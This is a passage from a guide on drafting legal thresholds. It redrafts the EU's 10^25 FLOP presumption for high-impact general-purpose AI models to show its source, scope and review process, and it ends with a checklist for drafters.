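The sentence omits where the number came from, what counts towards it, whether the developer can dispute the result, and who can change it. A fuller version might read:

> The Commission presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The total includes later training by the same developer and the generation of private training data, but excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Lawmakers chose this value in December 2023, when it was close to the training compute of the largest models. They did not calculate it from a level of risk, so a model may be dangerous below it or harmless above it. A developer whose model passes the threshold, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks and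 carry out the duties for models with systemic risk. It may train and sell the model. It may also present evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. By 1 March each year, the Commission publishes the number of models above the threshold, its best estimate of the largest training run, and its decision to raise, lower or keep the value, with reasons. A new value applies to training runs that start at least six months later. If the Commission makes no decision, the old value stays in force and the Commission explains the delay to the European Parliament.

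The first three paragraphs summarise the present rules and the history of the number. The yearly review is new, and the six-month period is a judgement about how much notice developers need. In an EU law, the second paragraph would normally go into a recital, which guides how the rule is interpreted but is not itself binding.

The redraft is much longer than the original, and a journalist or busy manager will want a single sentence, such as "The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, and requires extra safety work unless the developer proves otherwise." This leaves out the source and the review, but a reader won't mistake the number for a ban or a measurement of danger.

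### A checklist for drafters

1. State what the number is meant to track, such as harm, capability or the size of the leading models.
2. Record who produced it, when, by what method and under which assumptions.
3. Define the unit and what counts towards the total, and work through one example close to the threshold.
4. Call it a target, limit, trigger or rebuttable presumption, and write down what happens on each side of it.
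5. If there are several measures, check whether "and" or "or" gives the intended result.
6. Say who may dispute the result, with what evidence, and which duties apply in the meantime.
7. Give one body both a review date and the power to act, or require the body with that power to answer the reviewer's recommendations.
8. Set the interval between reviews by how fast the underlying quantity changes, and give enough notice for people to adapt.
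9. Write a one-sentence summary yourself, because otherwise somebody else will.
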